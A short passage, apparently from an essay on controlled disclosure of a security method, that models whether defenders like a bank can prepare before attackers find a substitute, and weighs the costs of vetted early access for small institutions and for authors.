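*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*T*)]

where *μ* is the defenders' rate of putting protection in place, *λ* is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute and *T* is the length of the early-access period. Suppose a bank takes six months on average to improve its fraud checks, so that *μ* is 2 per year, and well-resourced attackers have Commey's baseline rate of 0.95. A six-month period gives the bank a 52% chance of being ready first. Doubling the period to a year raises this to only 64%, and no period, however long, could raise it above 68%. Helping the bank to work faster would therefore do more good than a very long delay.

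Vetting disadvantages everyone outside the chosen group. A small bank or an independent security researcher may need the method as much as a large bank does, but be less likely to get access. Commey warns that restriction can delay defenders more than attackers in this way. Vetting also limits the author's credit, since a few dozen approved readers will usually produce fewer citations than a whole field. A student who needs strangers to notice her work would probably also need a confidential review that employers accept.
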